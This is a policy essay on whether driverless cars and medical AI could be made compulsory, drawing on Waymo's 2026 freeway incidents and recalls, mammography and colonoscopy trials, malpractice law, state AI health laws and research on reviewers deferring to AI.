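Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026 was a milder case. In May, some of its cars drove into construction zones. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June because they could pass closed ramps and enter such zones. Even after this correction, Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On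 The Same Day*. Around the same time, one drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The department acted because the problem had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrections (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo then stopped all its freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

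Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for a problem with closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed one problem with new software before filing the notice but was still working on the other.

Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. Eleven in six weeks may be few compared with what human drivers would have had over the same distance, but nobody outside the company can check this without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove. The incidents do show that all the cars shared a weakness that years of good results on city streets had not revealed. An accident at a construction site could also kill several workers at once, which is a reason to act without waiting for data on deaths.

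The suspension caused little disruption because people could still drive. Passengers took a slower route or another taxi. If the law had banned human driving, the same order would have closed California's freeways to almost everyone until Waymo found a fix. The longer such a ban lasted, the fewer people would remember how to drive. Sparrow and Howard mention this loss of skill as a danger of cars that still need human help, but it is also a danger of their own proposal, because human drivers are the fallback when driverless cars are suspended.

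A government could reduce the danger by requiring several companies with separately written software, so that one fault could not stop all their cars. The companies might still share a map, a chip or a mobile network. The country has good safety evidence for only one company.

### Software that changes after the test

A railway that fitted a Janney coupler in 1895 knew that the coupler would be the same in 1905, whereas Waymo keeps changing its product. Its 271 million miles combine results from many software versions and more than one kind of vehicle, and the company says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each. In October 2026, after all of the published evidence had been gathered, Waymo (2026) announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would start carrying passengers within weeks.

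Most software changes should make the cars safer, and Waymo tests each version before release. An update can also fix a whole fleet overnight, whereas carmakers had no quick way to reduce the force of the air bags in 20 million cars when those air bags were killing children. But an update can spread a mistake just as quickly.

An update that doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes could be noticed within a month. Its cars drive 4 million miles a week and have about 2.7 injury crashes in that time, so a month would have about 21 instead of 11, which is unlikely to be chance. An increase in deaths would take much longer to detect. Even if the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, there would be only one death about every twenty weeks, so an update could double the death rate for years before there were enough deaths to prove it. Injury figures are therefore the better warning,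 as long as the fault hurts people in ordinary crashes and not just in rare disasters. Installing each update on a tenth of the cars first would slow detection, but the other nine-tenths could keep running if something went wrong.

### Measured against earlier laws

Congress required automatic couplers on railways after a national count of dead and injured workers. The evidence of harm from human driving is even better, with 36,560 deaths counted in 2018 alone. Waymo's evidence about its driverless cars is also stronger in one respect than what Congress had in 1893, when nobody had measured how far automatic couplers reduced injuries. But it's weaker in that driverless cars from different makers haven't been compared on the same roads in anything like the brake trials at Burlington. The railways ran those trials themselves, as the future buyers, and invited rival inventors to compete.

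Governments banned white phosphorus matches once they knew that the phosphorus caused disease and factories could immediately make a safe match. Engineers often say that human error causes more than 90 per cent of crashes. Knowing this cause isn't enough to show that driverless cars are safer, because they can make errors that people usually don't, such as driving into a closed construction site behind a row of cones.

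The larger problem is that there are too few driverless cars. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars cover about one in every 15,000 of those miles. If the fleet doubled every year, it would take almost fourteen years to replace human drivers. A ban on human driving today would repeat Sri Lanka's mistake of forbidding fertiliser that people depended on when the substitute barely existed. A rule that applied only to new cars would be less disruptive, but it would still depend on a few companies that no law yet requires to license their technology.

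Regulators required air bags and automatic emergency braking because they forecast that the benefits would exceed the costs. Driverless cars might pass that test. Suppose a car travels 150,000 miles in its life, at a rate of 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. Preventing four-fifths of those deaths would be worth about $20,000 per car, at the Transportation Department's value of $13.7 million per life. Preventing injuries would add to that. Preventing only a fifth of the deaths would be worth about $5,000, and the data on deaths cannot yet rule out an effect that small. Waymo sells rides, not cars, so nobody knows what price to compare with these benefits.

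Although the air bag forecast was about three times too high and air bags killed some children, the rule's benefits were still worth at least what it cost. Waymo's figures show no group harmed in this way, since injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fell by more than 80 per cent. But the published totals don't separate smaller groups, such as children or people in wheelchairs, so they would not reveal a danger to them.

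The injury evidence is already good enough to support Slotkin's weaker claim on city streets like those Waymo has driven for years. A city that kept Waymo's cars off such streets on safety grounds, or required a human driver in each one, would need to explain why it discounts a record of 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about a thousand.

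## Whether medical AI could be required, and what doctors would lose

Waymo's figures show that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers, but don't yet show that they kill fewer. Anaesthetists similarly lacked evidence that oxygen monitoring reduced deaths when they made it standard, and no trial has shown this since.

### A monitor that nobody proved would save lives

A pulse oximeter clips onto a patient's finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs less of the red light and more of the infrared, so the device can work out the blood's oxygen level and sound an alarm if it falls. Anaesthetists used to watch for the skin turning blue, but that is a late sign, and a patient whose breathing tube goes into the gullet by mistake can suffer brain damage within minutes.

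The American Society of Anesthesiologists made oximetry part of its basic standards from 1990, and New Jersey wrote it into its hospital regulations. The largest trial, in 20,802 surgical patients, appeared a few years later. According to the review *Pulse oximetry*, monitored patients less often had too little blood flow to the heart, but they died or had complications after surgery about as often as unmonitored patients.

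The trial was far too small to settle the question. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* (Burn, Chilton and colleagues, 2014) uses a figure of 467 anaesthesia-related deaths per million operations in poorer countries. Even at that rate, each group in the trial would have had only about five such deaths. A trial would need roughly 200,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a 50% fall in those deaths, and more than six million to detect a 10% fall.

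Anaesthetists relied on the evidence they could get. In the large trial, staff noticed low oxygen in 7.9 per cent of monitored patients and 0.4 per cent of the others. Across several trials, monitoring cut episodes of low oxygen by 33 to 67 per cent. Doctors already knew how a lack of oxygen kills, and they could see the alarm work in their operating theatres. A false alarm took up a few seconds of their time, and the device took over none of their work.

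They were probably right. Burn and colleagues calculate that a $250 hand-held oximeter would be worth buying even in poor countries if it prevented just 1.7 per cent of anaesthesia-related deaths. But in 2020, after oximeters had been standard for thirty years, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that the devices missed low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones, a flaw that average results had concealed.

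### What the Swedish mammography trial found

AI that reads breast scans has much better trial evidence than the oximeter had. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either this standard method or screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them to check. The researchers then counted cancers diagnosed over the next two years in women whose scans had seemed clear.

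| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had about 44 per cent fewer scans to read. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI reduced cancers between screenings by 12 per cent, but that difference could easily be chance. The true effect could be anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI would not increase these cancers by more than 20 per cent.

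The trial assigned women to two similar groups at random, yet the table shows that doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 are probably cancers that would have appeared after the two years, in which case finding them early may have helped. Others may never have caused any harm, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. If all 65 were harmless, AI-supported screening would have found 77 per cent of the cancers that mattered, not 80.5 per cent. It's reassuring that AI improved detection of invasive cancers and not of the earliest kind, which are more likely to be harmless. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

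This evidence would support letting AI replace the second radiologist for low-risk scans. It might support requiring that in Sweden, if the next round of screening has equally good results. It would not support removing radiologists altogether, because at least one read every scan, as Gommers pointed out. The trial also used one AI system, one make of scanner and fairly experienced radiologists. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so an American law would need evidence from a different comparison.

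*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares an AI reading alone with the first human reader in about 116,000 screening cases. The AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the human 7.5, but the AI would have called back ten more women per 1,000 for further tests. AI already works without a specialist in one narrower task, checking people with diabetes for eye damage. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a system working alone caught 87 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 91 per cent of healthy patients.

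A law that simply required "AI" would also cover products that nobody had tested. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a program that warns of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, before independent researchers had checked it. They later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A mandate would therefore have to set a performance standard that each product must meet on patients like those it would serve.

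### Polish doctors who worked without AI again

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Trials have shown that AI helps doctors find them by marking possible growths on the screen. In one trial, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 55 per cent of patients, compared with 40 per cent for doctors without it. In another, the figures were 29 and 20 per cent. Most of the additional growths were small.

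In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors perform without this help once they are used to it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all by the same 19 experienced doctors. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely on the AI, according to Rogelberg (2025).

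Something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Since AI raised the rate in randomised trials, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions were different. Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill that takes years to learn.

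Nobody seems to have replicated the finding. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other direct study of how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a study by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal" that doctors who use these tools keep learning.

If the Polish result is entirely due to AI, doctors would find adenomas in about 9 to 14 more patients per hundred with the AI on, and in 6 fewer with it off. Patients would still benefit overall if the AI ran in more than about two-fifths of procedures. But the trials behind those gains tested doctors whose own skills had not yet declined, so the gains might shrink as those skills faded.

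### How lawsuits could make AI compulsory

Law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and computer scientist Joelle Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that medical AI may not need a mandate, because malpractice law could have the same effect. A patient who sues must usually show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent colleague. Once AI clearly diagnoses a disease better than doctors, a competent colleague would use it, and a doctor who didn't would risk a lawsuit.

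They expected that a doctor and a machine together would at first do better than either alone, because the two make different mistakes. As the machine improved, overruling it would become legally dangerous, and hospitals would see little reason to pay doctors to confirm its diagnoses. Fewer doctors would then learn to diagnose. Later systems would learn from medical records filled with the machine's own diagnoses, and hardly anyone would be able to tell when a system was wrong. A rule meant to protect patients could therefore make their care worse. The three authors proposed changing liability law so that doctors would keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

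Courts have pushed doctors this way before. In 1974 Washington State's Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma. Few doctors tested patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease, but the court said the test was cheap and harmless. Legislators tried to undo the ruling the next year, but the court applied the same reasoning in 1979. Oximeters also spread partly because some malpractice insurers gave discounts to anaesthetists who used them.

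Courts may not require medical AI soon, because they seldom overrule what doctors customarily do. Sánchez points out that using AI is not yet customary, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. But custom can change within a few years, as it did with oximeters, and the first British negligence claims in which AI may have played a part have already arrived.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors do face legal pressure to follow AI, but that the pressure depends on what jurors know. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes one in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. When no AI was involved, 56 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 73 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed. When participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, only 49 per cent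 sided with the patient. In a second study, about 75 per cent sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, but 53 per cent sided against one who had also read it beforehand. So lawsuits might also encourage doctors to keep making their own judgements.

The worry about machines learning from machines is strongest where a doctor's opinion is the only way to judge whether a diagnosis is right, as in much of psychiatry. For breast cancer, a biopsy shows whether a suspicious area was cancer, and cancers that appear later reveal some of the misses. Later systems can learn from those results even if every radiologist has retired. Doctors would still be needed as a fallback because one faulty update could affect every hospital at once, a risk that driverless cars share.

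Doctors can also practise. British breast-screening radiologists already test themselves on sets of old scans whose results are known, which puts no patient at risk. Colonoscopy is harder to practise that way, since the doctor has to steer the camera as well as look. If doctors did one procedure in ten without AI, they would miss adenomas in about one extra patient per hundred overall. That might be an acceptable risk for keeping the skill, but patients examined without AI should know that their doctor is more likely to miss an adenoma.

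### What state laws would let AI do

Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that 22 American states enacted 33 laws on AI in health care in the first seven months of 2026. The laws have conflicting aims.

Illinois took one of the strictest positions in August 2025, when it barred anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with a client's consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, make therapeutic decisions or produce treatment plans without a professional's review. Each violation can bring a $10,000 fine. Maine adopted similar limits in April 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

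A company cannot get an exemption from the Illinois ban by proving that its chatbot works. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among depressed people who used a therapy chatbot. This was weak evidence for replacing a therapist, because the trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list and staff monitored the messages. But even a perfect trial would not qualify a chatbot for a licence in Illinois, whereas an American railway can apply to run a train with one crew member if it can show that this is as safe as two.

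Utah's AI office lets companies operate under temporary agreements that relax existing rules, and a firm called Doctronic is using one to renew prescriptions for $4 each. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that the system may prescribe alone, and reviewers sample about 10 per cent of its decisions. In November 2026 a practitioner was still authorising every request. In October, Utah had approved three more pilots that could also eventually provide care without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

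The first 250 renewals can reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 250. The state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop pending further discussion. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argues that a renewal often calls for clinical judgement, because a patient may have new side effects or an overdue blood test. But people who cannot get an appointment may run out of their medicine, and a fair comparison would count what happens to them too.

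On 24 November 2026 Utah's AI office published a draft law that sorts clinical AI into three classes:

- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and a licensed clinician decides what to do.
- A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a clinician reviews the action afterwards.
- An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

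Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under one of the state's temporary agreements. Meaningful review means that a clinician evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and has the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards or confirming only that the program ran does not count. Nor does a process in which the output goes ahead unless someone objects, or a check by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information. Doctronic's planned 10 per cent sample would therefore not be meaningful review.

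The draft addresses part of Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau's argument. Under the draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it would in itself be negligent, and a hospital could not make staff use it as a condition of employment. But a court would presume that a clinician who followed a wrong AI output had acted properly, unless the error was reasonably detectable. A doctor who wrongly overruled the AI would apparently get no such presumption, so the draft could encourage the deference that its definition of review is meant to prevent.

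### A licence for the machine

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license companies whose AI can diagnose and prescribe by itself. Under its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a company would start with a provisional licence. After two years it could get a full one if its AI did at least as well as a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state missed its 90-day deadline for deciding on an application, the company would get a temporary licence by swearing that it met the requirements.

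The bill would make it hard for a state to tighten the rules later. A significant new restriction would need substantial evidence of danger to patients and six votes from a nine-member advisory board. Officials could cap the number of patients during the trial period, but a small trial could still grow quickly. The AI could treat consenting patients outside the cap if a physician attested that they lived in an area short of doctors, had a serious illness or could not get timely care.

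| | Illinois law | Utah draft | Cicero bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| May AI treat patients without human review? | No (therapy only) | Only under a temporary agreement | Yes, with a licence |
| Proof needed to start | No proof is enough | Set in each agreement | State benchmarks, or a sworn statement if the state is late |
| Proof needed for permanent permission | No proof is enough | The draft offers none | Performance at least equal to a prudent human's |

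The Cicero bill is the only one of the three that sets a human benchmark, which is the right comparison if the aim is to reduce mistakes. Its weakness is that it favours the company by default when evidence is missing. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) notes that the bill includes a warning against protecting doctors' incomes, while its cap on some damages and its rules for insurers would benefit AI companies. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, proposed instead that states authorise an AI system for one defined function at a time, based on evidence that it performs well. That would suit the current evidence better, since an AI that reads mammograms well may be unable to assess drug interactions.

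### When the reviewer defers to the machine

Most of these proposals treat a human reviewer as a safeguard, at least for the riskiest uses. Experiments suggest that the reviewer often follows the machine. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Real systems make far fewer errors, so the effect in a hospital may differ in size.

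AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. Ten British screening radiologists read 60 scans with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, they caught 71 per cent when working alone but only 39 per cent when they could see its prompts. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a larger test in which half of the 758 scans showed cancer. AI reduced the share of cancers that radiologists caught from 81 to 75 per cent, but raised the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared from 67 to 86 per cent. The radiologists seem to have shifted their readings towards the AI's results whether or not that helped.

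Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a trial of 50 American doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult written cases, and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, and today's models are much stronger.

A reviewer could make an AI's results worse, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer who usually agrees with it catches 60 of those errors but also overrules it on 1 per cent of the 9,800 scans it got right, adding 98 errors and raising the total from 200 to 238. To reduce the total, this reviewer would have to overrule fewer than about six in every thousand correct readings. That limit falls as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch. This calculation counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who caught mainly the deadly ones could still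 be worth having.

Telling reviewers that they may rely too much on AI may not be enough to prevent it. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of this possible tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the tendency also depends on working conditions, which the maker does not control. In one trial, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when the AI's advice was wrong, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

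The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI, so people and machines can work well together. Sánchez suggests that this is easier when the machine points to a spot a doctor can quickly inspect than when it offers a complete diagnosis that takes as long to check as to make. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

Utah's draft would rule out reviewers who have too little time, but it would not show whether the remaining reviewers were catching errors. A hospital could test this by occasionally slipping in an old scan with a deliberately wrong AI reading and recording whether the reviewer noticed. Airports already test security staff similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.
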